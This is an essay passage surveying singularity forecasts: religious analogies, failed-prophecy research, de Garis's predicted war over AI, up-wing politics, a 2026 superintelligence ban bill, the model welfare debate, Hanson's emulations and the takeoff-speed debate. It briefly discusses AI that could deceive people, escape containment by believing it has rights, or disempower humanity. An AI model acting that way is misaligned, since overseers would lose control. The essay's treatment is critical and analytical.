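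They are right that the ideas influenced the industry. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, met their early investor Peter Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Google hired Kurzweil in 2012. Their account of how the movements are related is less convincing. In 2023, Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected that an earlier version of the argument ignored left-wing transhumanists and treated loose connections as a conspiracy. The seven movements also include both people who want to build powerful AI quickly and people who want governments to stop it. Even if the ideas have disreputable origins, that would not show whether anyone can build such an AI.

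Kurzweil replies that he reached his views by studying trends, not by looking for a substitute for faith, although he grants that the similarities are understandable. He also made fun of the charge in the 2005 book by posing for a photograph as a street preacher, with a sign announcing that the singularity was near. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, answered that religious analogies can be found for any scenario. If tiny networked processors filled the environment until it seemed alive, for example, the nearest religion would be animism, the belief that natural things have spirits, which involves no apocalypse. He thought the analogies arose because technology now bears on the deepest questions about mind. The questions do overlap, as in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), which gathered the views of six executives, researchers, futurists and philosophers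 and also covered whether AI can be good.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, applied the charge to both sides in a January 2026 essay, writing that prophecies of salvation and of doom are equally unhelpful for dealing with the real world. This is sensible advice about how to reason, though either outcome could still occur.

### What the resemblance can show

A forecast can sound religious and still be correct. A physicist who warned in 1939 that one bomb might soon destroy a city would have sounded like the Book of Revelation. Whether Kurzweil's claims about the price of computing are correct depends on actual prices, regardless of whether he hopes to live forever. However, no measurement can test his claim that the universe has a purpose.

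A resemblance to religion is more useful as a warning about bias, because people who badly want an event may expect it too soon or interpret the evidence too favorably. The writer Kevin Kelly proposed that forecasters tend to predict that a life-saving technology will arrive just before their own deaths. Kurzweil was born in 1948, so he will be 81 in 2029, 84 in 2032 and 97 in 2045.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no sign that forecasters timed the event to their own lifespans. But more than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made, which suggests that many dates had little evidence behind them. Kurzweil does not fit that pattern. In 1999 he predicted human-level AI in thirty years, and he has kept the same date since.

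The evidence of bias is stronger in how Kurzweil grades his own predictions. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made in 1999 for the year 2009, and judged 127 of them, or 86%, correct or essentially correct. Volunteers whom Armstrong organised to check the 2009 predictions found only about half of them right, and later judged more than half of his predictions for 2019 false. Getting half right over ten years is still respectable for bold forecasts. The religious comparison would lead us to expect a gap like this between his assessment and the volunteers', but forecasters with no interest in immortality also overrate their own accuracy.

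### When the date passes

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) suggests that if 2045 passes without a singularity, believers will become more convinced. In it, the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife who said she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group under false pretences.

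No saucers came, and early that morning Martin announced a new message, that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity now sought out reporters and tried to win converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with events. People who had given up jobs and reputations for the prophecy could ease the discomfort by finding others who agreed with them. Festinger and his coauthors suggested that early Christianity might have spread for a similar reason.

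Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared this account with Festinger's newly opened papers and with UFO magazines of the period. He found that the group had been seeking converts for months. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's chief followers, had published her warnings in a magazine and announced a book, and Martin believed that aliens had told her to spread the news. The psychologists also interpreted similar events differently. Martin spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery salesman in early December, which they treated as a sign of how little recruiting she did, but they presented her hour-and-a-half lecture to an air force sergeant on 18 December as vigorous recruiting.

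The observers also influenced the group they were studying. Martin's followers took Riecken for a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry", and he encouraged them. On the night the prophecy failed, he dismissed Martin's first explanation and left the house. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after he had returned and declared that his doubts were gone. Another observer invented a prophetic dream and faked messages from space. According to *Alarm Bells Went Off*, in The Debrief, the psychologists and their observers made up a third of the group.

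The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up, and Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings. This is strong evidence against the book's account of her group, but weaker evidence against the theory of cognitive dissonance in general. A commenter in the online discussion *debunking when prophecy fails* said that psychologists who saw their prediction fail and then campaigned for it anyway would be a better example of the theory than Martin.

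The historian Aaron Gulyas raised a more important objection in comments to The Debrief. Martin and the Laugheads gave up the flood prediction, but their commitment to UFOs and messages from space deepened. Kelly does not count this deeper commitment as surviving belief, because Festinger's claim concerned the specific prophecy. But it matters a great deal to anyone asking whether a failed date overturns a belief system.

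Other studies suggest that decline is more common than renewed zeal. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden followed a Pentecostal group whose predicted disaster did not happen, and saw no campaign for converts afterwards. Robert Balch and colleagues found that a Baha'i sect lost members, conviction and enthusiasm when its date passed. Failed dates also reduced recruiting among Jehovah's Witnesses, but they survived as a large organisation. Kelly (2023), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, disputes the common view that religious groups usually survive such failures, and in the later paper he blames that view on survivorship bias, since scholars can more easily find groups that still exist. "Fatal" is too strong as a general rule. William Miller predicted that Christ would return in 1844, and most of his followers drifted away when this failed, but a remnant founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church,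 which now has more than 20 million members.

The religion scholar J. Gordon Melton argued that a group can survive a failed date if more than one prediction holds it together. Believers in the singularity share no single date. Vinge's predicted period ends in 2030, Kurzweil's date is 2045, and many others expect the event without naming a year. Laughead had lost his post at a university health centre before the flood was due. Most believers in the singularity have not given up jobs or homes for a particular day, so they would find it easier than he did to revise a forecast.

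## Forecasts of new ideologies and new values, 1999 to 2016

Kurzweil described a philosophy that he thought suited an age of intelligent machines, but he said little about why other people would adopt it. Other writers predicted which beliefs would divide or govern the world once technology had transformed it. Some expected a new politics of technology to replace left and right, and one expected billions to die in a war over machines. The historian Ian Morris and the economist Robin Hanson instead inferred future values from how people, or copies of people, would make a living.

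### Future shock levels

In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky borrowed Toffler's phrase for "Future Shock Levels", a scale of how much imagined change a person can accept calmly:

| Level | What the person accepts calmly | Who Yudkowsky thought was there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Technology in everyday use | Most people |
| 1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | Programmers and early adopters |
| 2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets, major genetic engineering | Science fiction fans |
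| 3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, copying minds into computers | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| 4 | The singularity and the end of life as we know it | Very few people |

Yudkowsky intended the scale as a guide to persuasion. He thought someone who still worried about virtual reality could probably cope with hearing about medical immortality, but that nanotechnology would frighten them even if they believed in it. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, told readers they had found their own level if lower ones seemed boring and higher ones flaky. It called the scale a tool of "memetic engineering", meaning the deliberate spreading of ideas, and suggested rewording level 4 to make it easier on newcomers.

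Users of the scale soon changed its meaning. Yudkowsky complained on a mailing list that nearly everyone used it to measure what fascinated people, when he had meant it to measure what no longer shocked them. He joked that by his own measure New Agers were at about minus three, since pyramids could still impress them. Accepting an idea calmly is also different from believing it. In the online discussion *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a commenter who had once been enthusiastic about the singularity was comfortable talking about any scenario, however wild, without expecting it to happen. The commenter also said that only people high on the scale think moving up it makes anyone more correct.

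Nobody seems to have tested whether people's reactions follow this order. The arrival of AI suggests that they don't. By 2026 ordinary people talked to AI systems at work and at home, while medical immortality and trips to other planets, which are one level lower on the scale, remained far off. Most of these people had not worked up to AI through science fiction. They got used to these systems by using them, which suggests that familiarity matters more than how radical an idea sounds in advance. They could also use them every day without changing their minds about God or politics.

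### De Garis and the war over godlike machines

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis expected machine intelligence to provoke hatred. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) predicted brain-like computers within one or two human generations. He extended the argument in a 2005 book, *The Artilect War*, and summarised the book in a 2008 paper with the same title. An "artilect", or artificial intellect, is a machine with godlike intelligence. De Garis thought the question of whether to build one would dominate world politics in this century, as the question of who should own capital had dominated the previous two.

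He expected humanity to split into three camps. Cosmists would want to build artilects, and this cause would be a "scientist's religion" that gave awe and purpose to people who regard the old faiths as superstition. Terrans, named after the Latin word for the earth, would want to stop them because an artilect might come to see people as pests. Cyborgs would want to become artilects by adding components to their brains. Terrans would see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect, and Terran parents would be horrified to watch their children turn into something alien.

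His argument that this would lead to a world war begins with hardware. De Garis extrapolated Moore's law to about 2020, when he expected engineers to store one bit on a single atom. A handheld object would then hold about 10²⁴ bits. If each bit could switch 10¹⁵ times a second, the object would perform roughly 10⁴⁰ operations a second, a trillion trillion times as many as the 10¹⁶ he gave for a brain. IBM researchers stored a bit on a single atom in 2017, but only in a laboratory at very low temperatures. A pocket-sized 8-terabyte drive stores about 6 × 10¹³ bits, roughly one sixteen-billionth of what he forecast.

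This error barely affects the rest of the argument, which depends on machines becoming more capable than people, but not a trillion trillion times more capable. De Garis also knew that speed was not enough. The best supercomputers of 2008 nearly matched his figure for the brain, but he wrote that they were far from intelligent. Like Kurzweil, he wrongly expected brain science to provide what was missing.

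He then argued that economic and military competition would make artilects hard to stop. He predicted that intelligent products would become the world's largest industry, and that the defence ministries of China and the United States could not let each other get ahead. This part of the forecast has held up best. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes President Trump telling the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was ahead of China.

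De Garis expected political parties to form around the camps as machines caught up with people. As evidence, he cited votes he held after his talks on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe people out. The result usually fell between 60/40 and 40/60. He thought such an even division would make the war more bitter, but he also noticed that most people, himself included, had mixed feelings. An evenly split audience with mixed feelings is very different from two sides ready to fight a war, and people who attend a talk on godlike machines are not a representative sample of humanity.

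De Garis's scenario continues with assassinations of company heads and arson at robot factories. The Terrans reason that killing a few million Cosmists is better than losing billions of human lives. Some people would accept that reasoning, and a few might act on it. However, many opponents of abortion also believe they are trying to stop killing on an enormous scale. Extremists among them have murdered at least eleven people in the United States since 1993 and have bombed or burned clinics, but almost all the others have kept to votes, lawsuits and protests. Most people who believe the stakes are enormous do not turn to violence, and scattered violence does not usually grow into war.

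De Garis expected the Terrans to strike while they could still win, before any artilect existed. They would seize a world government, which he thought would probably exist by mid-century, and begin purging the Cosmists, who would be armed and ready. This is the weakest part of his argument. No world government is in prospect, and Terrans who controlled one would not need a purge, because they could close the chip factories and inspect the data centres. Advanced chips come from a small number of very expensive plants, which are much easier to find than individual Cosmists. If the defence ministries were already committed to building artilects, as de Garis also argued, the Terrans would have little chance of seizing power.

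He based his figure of billions of deaths, or "gigadeath", on a graph of three past wars: the Napoleonic Wars with 1 million deaths, the First World War with 20 million and the Second with 50 to 100 million. If the toll rose from 1 million in 1815 to 75 million in 1945, it doubled every 21 years and would reach about 8 billion in 2085 at the same rate. But historians usually put the toll of the Napoleonic Wars nearer 5 million, and using that figure lowers the result for 2085 to about 1.4 billion.

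The graph also leaves out the sixty years before he drew it, in which no war came close to the toll of 1945. At best, it shows how many people a major war might kill, and nuclear weapons are a better reason than its three points to fear a very high number. It is not evidence that people will fight over AI. His figures for the past are also imprecise. The paper gives 300 million political deaths in the twentieth century, while *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay that makes the same argument, gives about 200 million.

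Even if each of these six steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the last would be about 26%, and several deserve much less than 80%. De Garis nonetheless called the war likely. At the time, he was directing a four-year project in China to build an artificial brain. He had said on television in 2000 that he feared for his grandchildren.

### FM-2030, Fuller and the end of left and right

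Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian novelist who had worked for the United Nations, was a more cheerful predecessor of de Garis's Cosmists. He changed his name to FM-2030 because he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030. Bidoun's *The Future Takes Forever* quotes his slogan, "Neither Right nor Left — I am Up". In *Up-Wingers* (1973), he argued that left and right were both resigned to the basic human predicament, above all to death, and only wanted to make life more comfortable within it, while up-wingers accepted no limit as permanent.

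FM-2030 was unusually specific about what would replace the old beliefs. In the manifesto reprinted in Mahmag's *FM2030- Esfandiari* (2006), he called for a world without nations, races or ethnic loyalties, in which everyone votes directly and electronically on important decisions. Every child would be genetically planned and would belong "biologically and socially to the whole world", which would free children from what he called the traumas of exclusive parenthood. He also complained that people's attitudes and ideologies had not caught up with their powers. This is Ogburn's idea of cultural lag, except that FM-2030 treated the delay as a fault.

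His predicted dates have proved inaccurate. In a 1981 magazine article, part of which appears in Gizmodo's *Up-Wing Priorities (1981)*, he predicted that the world would reach "a new orbit in history" around 2010 and that death would be rare by then. More than 50 million people died in 2010. He had died of pancreatic cancer in 2000, at 69, and his body is stored frozen in Arizona. He was right that people would consult doctors, take lessons and bank remotely, but these changes did not bring the new beliefs he expected or end the family, the nation or the elected parliament.

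In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*, the sociologist Steve Fuller predicted a "90-degree revolution" in which political coalitions would shift from left and right to "up" and "down". He said that left and right are both uneasy alliances. The left combines technocrats, who want experts to plan society, with communitarians, who put local bonds first, and the right combines traditionalists with libertarians. Fuller predicted that the communitarians and traditionalists would join in a cautious "down" camp, and the technocrats and libertarians in a risk-taking "up" camp.

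The camps would disagree about how to treat risk. Under the precautionary principle, people avoid actions that might cause serious harm until they know more. Fuller and Veronika Lipinska defended the opposite, "proactionary" principle in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), arguing that societies learn by taking risks and can compensate those who are harmed. In the interview, Fuller added that a species that refuses to change in a changing world may die out. Compensation is a reasonable response to many kinds of damage, such as a failed crop or a polluted river, but it can't address the risk that de Garis's Terrans fear, an accident that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

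Fuller cited the Pope's environmentalism as evidence of the new alignment, because he thought it looked progressive but aimed to restore a natural order. This is only one example, and popes have distrusted both socialism and free markets since the nineteenth century. Fuller doubted that the up camp would soon win elections, since rich libertarians were trying to escape the state while technocrats depended on trade unions and other interest groups.

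Noema's *A New Political Compass* traces left and right to the aftermath of Europe's wars of religion, when thinkers moved the purpose of politics from glorifying God to serving Man. On this view, both sides were arguing about how human beings could flourish. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, follows the political theorist Dan Zimmer in arguing that both new camps put life in general above humanity. The up wing values intelligence wherever it occurs, including in machines, while the down wing values the web of living things in which people are one species among many.

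Thomas, who sides with the down wing, believes that the up wing now has great influence in large technology companies and the American government. But he describes an alliance between technology billionaires and Trump's movement. If he is right, libertarians have joined nationalists and religious conservatives in a coalition much closer to the old right than to Fuller's new coalition. Thomas also concedes that few people in the down wing would call themselves "down".

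### A superintelligence ban and the welfare of machines

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, two leading progressives in the American Congress, introduced a bill that de Garis's Terrans might have proposed. As they outline it, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop an AI system that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition sets a low threshold, since most writers reserve "superintelligence" for machines well beyond human level. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any such system. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

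The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the agency had written safety rules, and would ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people or modify themselves. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, and by December it had not become law.

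Events partly support both forecasts. De Garis correctly predicted that elected politicians would argue about whether to permit machines superior to people, though he expected this later in the century. Fuller's forecast fits a conference held a week before the bill's release, which Sanders attended alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. According to Cappelletti, the debate had "scrambled political alliances" across the country.

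De Garis expected builders and opponents to be different people, but several employees of AI companies endorsed the ban. One worked on safety at OpenAI, and another, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thought catastrophe was the most likely result of the present course. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also wanted more government oversight than Trump did. Trump wants to win a race against China, and national rivalry is a much older motive than the wish to build a god. Casar welcomed the medical breakthroughs that AI might bring and said that the bill would leave many systems alone. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that also fears superintelligence, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

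The opponents also rely on ordinary politics. They want a department, an advisory board and a treaty, which Sanders compared to Reagan's nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union. These methods don't fit Fuller's division either, because he placed technocrats with the risk-takers, and putting experts in charge of licensing a technology is highly technocratic. A shared position on one issue is also not a realignment. Sanders and Bannon would have to agree about immigration and public health care as well before anyone could say that left and right had given way.

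The dispute over how to treat AI systems themselves fits even less well. De Garis had anticipated the subject when he asked philosophers to found an "artilect ethics" that would consider the rights of machines. In October 2026 Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced, among other changes, a rule on abusive behaviour towards its AI models. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) quotes the rule as forbidding "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior". The rule covers only extreme cases. Anthropic does not say that its model Claude is conscious. In what it calls a constitution, a long document about Claude's intended character, it describes the question as uncertain enough to call for caution.

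Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, had already objected to this approach in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026). He argued that Anthropic's reasoning is circular, because the company trains Claude on a text that describes its moral status as uncertain and then takes an interest when Claude expresses uncertainty. He also criticized the company for encouraging human-like traits, and argued that consciousness probably depends on a living body. He worried most about control, writing that a machine that believes it has rights may be impossible to contain and that a general belief in such rights would "shake the foundations of our society".

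The point about circularity is strong, since a model's remarks about itself are poor evidence if its makers trained it to make them. Likewise, a model trained to deny having feelings would give no evidence that it lacks them. On biology, Suleyman grants that the science is unsettled, which is hard to reconcile with his flat statement that AIs are not conscious. His worry about control does not depend on whether they are. Teaching a conscious future machine to expect rights might still make it harder to govern, and people would then have to weigh their safety against its interests.

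Neither of the older forecasts distinguishes the two sides. De Garis would have to call both companies Cosmists because they build advanced AI, yet neither worships it. Fuller's division doesn't separate them either, because both sides appeal to caution, though about different dangers. Anthropic wants to avoid mistreating something that might be able to suffer, and Suleyman wants to avoid losing control of something powerful.

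Public opinion may move separately from both. In a University of Waterloo survey of 300 Americans, cited by TechSpot, 67% attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and frequent users were more likely to do so. The sample is small, and the survey cannot show whether using the chatbot led people to believe it was conscious or whether people who already believed this used it more.

### Morris: values and energy

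Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford, tried to explain why values change before saying how they might change in the future. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), he recalled a dig in northern Greece in 1982, where an old man rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him with a heavy sack. When someone asked why she wasn't riding, the man answered that she didn't have a donkey. Morris came to think the man was behaving sensibly by the standards of a farming society, and that Morris's own dismay came from living in an industrial one.

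His thesis is that the way a society captures energy limits how it can organise itself, and that this in turn favours certain values. Simplified, his account of what each kind of society approves looks like this:

| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per person per day | Under 10,000 kilocalories | 10,000 to 30,000 | Up to 230,000 |
| Political inequality | Bad | Good | Bad |
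| Inequality of wealth | Bad | Good | Tolerable |
| Inequality between the sexes | Tolerable | Good | Bad |
| Violence | Tolerable | Tolerable within limits | Bad |

Morris argues that each age gets the thought it needs. Foragers move often and own little, so a would-be chief has few ways to make others obey. Farming supports far more people but requires steady labour, secure property and someone to organise armies and irrigation. He argues that farming societies whose members accepted kings, masters and husbands as natural superiors outcompeted those whose members did not. Fossil fuels then created economies that need educated, mobile workers and large numbers of customers. Societies that freed serfs, gave votes to the poor and brought women into paid work did better.

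The thesis explains why many unconnected farming societies had kings and kept women subordinate, but it fits recent cases less well. Qatar uses more energy per person than almost any other country, yet it remains a monarchy with marked inequality between men and women. Morris could answer that Qatar sells fuel instead of running a typical industrial economy, but that would make people's work the cause of their values, with energy only an indirect influence. In the United States, energy use per person stopped rising in the 1970s, while attitudes to women's careers and homosexuality continued to change a great deal.

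In an earlier book, *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010), Morris had built an index of social development from energy use, the size of the largest city, military power and information technology. The index rose to about 900 points between the last ice age and the year 2000. If recent trends continued, it would reach 5,000 points by 2103, which implied cities of 140 million people and energy use of 1.3 million kilocalories per person per day. He thought the century would end either in something like Kurzweil's Singularity or in "Nightfall", a collapse he named after an Isaac Asimov story. Climate change, famine, migration, disease and failing states could cause it, and nuclear weapons could make it worse than any earlier collapse.

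By Morris's reasoning, survivors of a Nightfall who returned to farming would eventually return to farmers' values, and a Singularity would make present values obsolete, as farming did with foragers' values. But Morris arrives at the choice between these two outcomes by extending a curve, which leaves out the possibility that the curve will bend, as the curve of world population already has. His own history also gives little support to an abrupt change of belief, since farmers' values took thousands of years to spread and fossil-fuel users' values took about two hundred.

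The 2015 book includes replies from four critics. The classicist Richard Seaford thought that Morris had read the assumptions of modern capitalism back into all of history, and that the phrase "the thought it needs" does not specify whose needs are meant, since a landlord and a serf need different things. Jonathan Spence, a historian of China, objected that such broad categories leave out what life was like for the people in them. The novelist Margaret Atwood doubted that a collapse would simply return people to an earlier stage, because modern people depend on fragile systems and most do not know how to farm or forage.

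The philosopher Christine Korsgaard raised the most difficult problem for Morris by distinguishing the values people hold from those they ought to hold. People who believe in equality think it is right, and they would have reason to doubt it if they became convinced that their belief was merely an adaptation to coal and oil. If Morris's theory were true and everyone accepted it, it might therefore weaken the values it explains. Morris replied that he could find no moral values apart from those that people in real societies hold. His reply answers her only if history can settle what is right as well as what people have thought right.

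### Hanson: the values of copied minds

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) also links values to the economy, but for minds that do not yet exist. An em, short for emulation, is a computer copy of a particular human brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, model how each type of cell behaves and run the combined model as a program. The em would remember the original person's life and could do the same work. Hanson assumes that ems will arrive within about a century, before any other human-level AI, and that their makers will understand them too poorly to redesign them much.

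He then relied on ordinary economics. Suppose an em's work is worth $50 an hour and the computer that runs it costs $2 an hour. Anyone can profit by running another copy, and people will keep doing so until the extra work is worth only about $2. Wages therefore fall close to the cost of running an em. Ems need not go hungry or cold, since they can live in pleasant virtual surroundings, but they must work most of the time. Humans cannot compete at such wages, so they retire and live on their investments, if they have any.

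Employers would also choose carefully whom to copy. If a million jobs called for a good lawyer, they could copy the best available one a million times. Hanson expected most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand people, chosen because they were clever, disciplined and willing to work very long hours. Values would change by replacement rather than persuasion. A billion ems might soon share a conviction that one productive person held in 2080, while every human kept their existing beliefs.

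Hanson expected selection to shape how ems view death. An em that needs a small job done could make a "spur", a copy that works for a few hours and then ends. He expected ems to regard this less as dying than as forgetting an afternoon, because those terrified of it would be poor workers and leave few copies. This answers Vinge's question about what copying would do to the idea of a self, without arguing about which view of the self is true.

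Hanson predicted the wider outlook of ems using a distinction between forager and farmer values much like Morris's. He thinks that foragers' values come more naturally to people, and that farming societies maintained theirs through religion, shame and pressure to conform. As industry made people rich, the pressure eased and they drifted back towards leisure, equality and sexual freedom. Ems would again be poor in the relevant sense, so he expected them to work hard, be more religious and accept rank more readily, as farmers did. Surveys find that people in poor countries are on average more religious than people in rich ones.

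Foragers also lived close to subsistence but did not have farmers' values, so low wages alone cannot produce those values. Hanson therefore has to rely on the em world's crowded cities, hierarchies and competition, which are less certain to favour piety than hard work. Early ems would also remember growing up in rich countries and would bring the habits they formed there with them.

In a 2016 review, Scott Alexander argued that Hanson's future was not strange enough. Once minds are programs, competition should reward anyone who can edit them, and small changes could soon remove the love, leisure and religion that Hanson describes. Hanson could reply that brains are too tangled to edit easily. But he also expected the typical em to think about a thousand times faster than a person, so ems would have two thousand subjective years to learn how in two calendar years. The economist Bryan Caplan,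 a colleague of Hanson's, argued that human owners would select above all for obedience, so most ems would be docile slaves. Governments could also interfere. If a law allowed only ten copies of each person, wages would stay well above the cost of the computer and much of Hanson's argument would no longer hold, though the country would risk losing business to others without such a law.

So far the objection to the starting point has proved the most serious. Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their own fields had progressed towards human ability in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10%, so he estimated that ordinary AI would need another two to four centuries. By 2026 AI systems were doing much professional work, and nobody had emulated even a mouse's brain.

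Some of Hanson's economics applies to AI models, because a company can run as many copies of a model as it has computers for. His account of values applies less well, because the employers he imagined had to choose among people and take their minds more or less as they found them, whereas AI developers can train a model towards the character they want. Anthropic, in a passage that Suleyman quotes, describes its constitution as directly shaping Claude's behaviour. Competition still has some effect, because customers can abandon a model they dislike.

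## Sudden or gradual: the dispute since 2008

Eight years before *The Age of Em*, Hanson and Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing about how machine intelligence would arrive on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects their posts and a debate they held in person in 2011. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI improving itself so fast that nobody else can catch up. Both men assumed that machines could surpass people, but they disagreed about whether one project would race ahead or the whole economy would speed up together.

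### One project or a whole economy

Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might go from modest ability to overwhelming superiority within weeks or even hours. His main evidence was human evolution. Human brains have much the same design as chimpanzee brains and evolved from those of our common ancestor in only a few million years, yet only humans have walked on the moon. He thought a few more improvements of that kind might have equally large effects. He also considered history a poor guide, because no inventor has been able to redesign their own brain, whereas an AI could rewrite its own program.

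Hanson replied with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. He argued that such a company would not take over the world, because its own tools would be a small part of what it needs, and it would have to buy the rest from others. His real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, whose Californian laboratory developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s to make its own staff better at inventing. Engelbart's ideas spread around the world, but his laboratory never outpaced everyone else. Hanson also believed that a mind's power comes mostly from a large store of knowledge and specialised skills, which many firms would produce and trade.

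An economist writing for Econlib agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence would emerge gradually and in a decentralised way, but doubted that one was plausible. He argued that people learn more about the world by observing it than by imagining it, which would limit what a mind could gain by thinking harder.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky predicted the AI of 2026 very well. A fairly simple learning method, used on an enormous scale, has produced systems that can write, program and prove theorems. This fits Yudkowsky's faith in general methods better than Hanson's emphasis on specialised knowledge. But the systems needed huge quantities of chips, electricity and text from the rest of the economy, and several companies have kept pace with one another, as Hanson would expect. Yudkowsky could answer that no system has yet reached the level at which runaway self-improvement begins.

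### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's view of the economy came from dividing history into long periods of steady exponential growth, which he called growth modes. The doubling time stays roughly constant within a mode and drops sharply when a new one begins:

| Mode | Began | Economy doubled about every | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years | |
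| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 1,000 years | 250-fold |
| Industry | 18th century | 15 years | 67-fold |

If a fourth mode brought a speed-up in the same range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Each change of mode also took less time than the economy had been taking to double, so the next one might take less than fifteen years.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the AI revolution Hanson expected as "a gradual affair", in which inventors build on one another's work over decades or centuries. This fairly describes how Hanson thinks invention works, but it understates how fast he thought growth might become. He thought the economy might come to double every month, which would mean growing about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about the speed of growth than about who would share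 in it.

Two changes of mode are a weak basis for predicting a third. Hunters left no economic records, so Hanson had to infer their output from rough population estimates. Roodman fitted a single accelerating curve to the period since 10,000 BCE, rather than dividing it into separate modes. Hanson's table gives some reason to think another acceleration is possible, but not that machines would cause it.

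### Christiano's case for slow takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. AI Impacts reports that Nick Bostrom called it fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop the method of training chatbots from human feedback, instead defined takeoff as slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

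World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years would take growth of 19% a year, faster than China has managed in any year since it began opening its economy in 1978. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. In a fast takeoff, output might keep growing at 3% until a laboratory finished a machine that doubled it within a year.

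Christiano argued for slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasoned that it is easier to build a somewhat worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. The weaker AI would already have transformed the economy, which would be growing very quickly by the time the stronger one arrived. He conceded that nuclear weapons were a major exception to this pattern.

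He also answered the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for scientific ability, so it could produce a species nearly human in design but nearly useless at research. AI developers try to make each model useful, so he expected a system slightly short of human level to be much more valuable than a chimpanzee. This reply is persuasive for abilities that developers can measure and sell, but weaker for those that nobody trains for directly and that might appear only above some threshold.

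Some critics objected to using economic output at all, because an AI could become too powerful for anyone to stop before its effects showed up in the statistics. Christiano also became less confident in slow takeoff. A comment on the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* that appears to be his raises the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40 and 50%, mostly in scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast.

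"Slow" was an unfortunate word for this view, because progress without a single jump could still be sudden for anyone planning a career. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, which would be terrifying even though the slope is continuous. In Tom Davidson's model, AI took about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them, and became greatly superhuman within another year.

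### Past jumps in technology

If one invention can suddenly put a technology far ahead of its trend, there should be examples in the past. AI Impacts looked for them in 37 technological trends, including the size of ships, the power of explosives and the speed of travel across the Atlantic. The researchers extended each earlier line or exponential curve and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate each new record represented. For instance, if a speed record had been rising by 2 kilometres an hour each year and a new vehicle beat it by 300, the jump would equal 150 years of progress.

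*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten clear jumps, each equal to more than a century of progress. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the first nonstop transatlantic flight in 1919 and the first nuclear weapons in 1945. Discover Magazine reported an early estimate that the nuclear jump equaled about 6,000 years of progress. Grace also lists five clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years, and 48 others that were smaller or less certain.

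Finding ten large jumps in 37 trends is less remarkable than it may sound, since several of the trends cover centuries and the researchers chose many of them because someone had suggested that they contained a jump. Some of the jumps also mattered little. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was far larger than any earlier ship but lost its owners a fortune.

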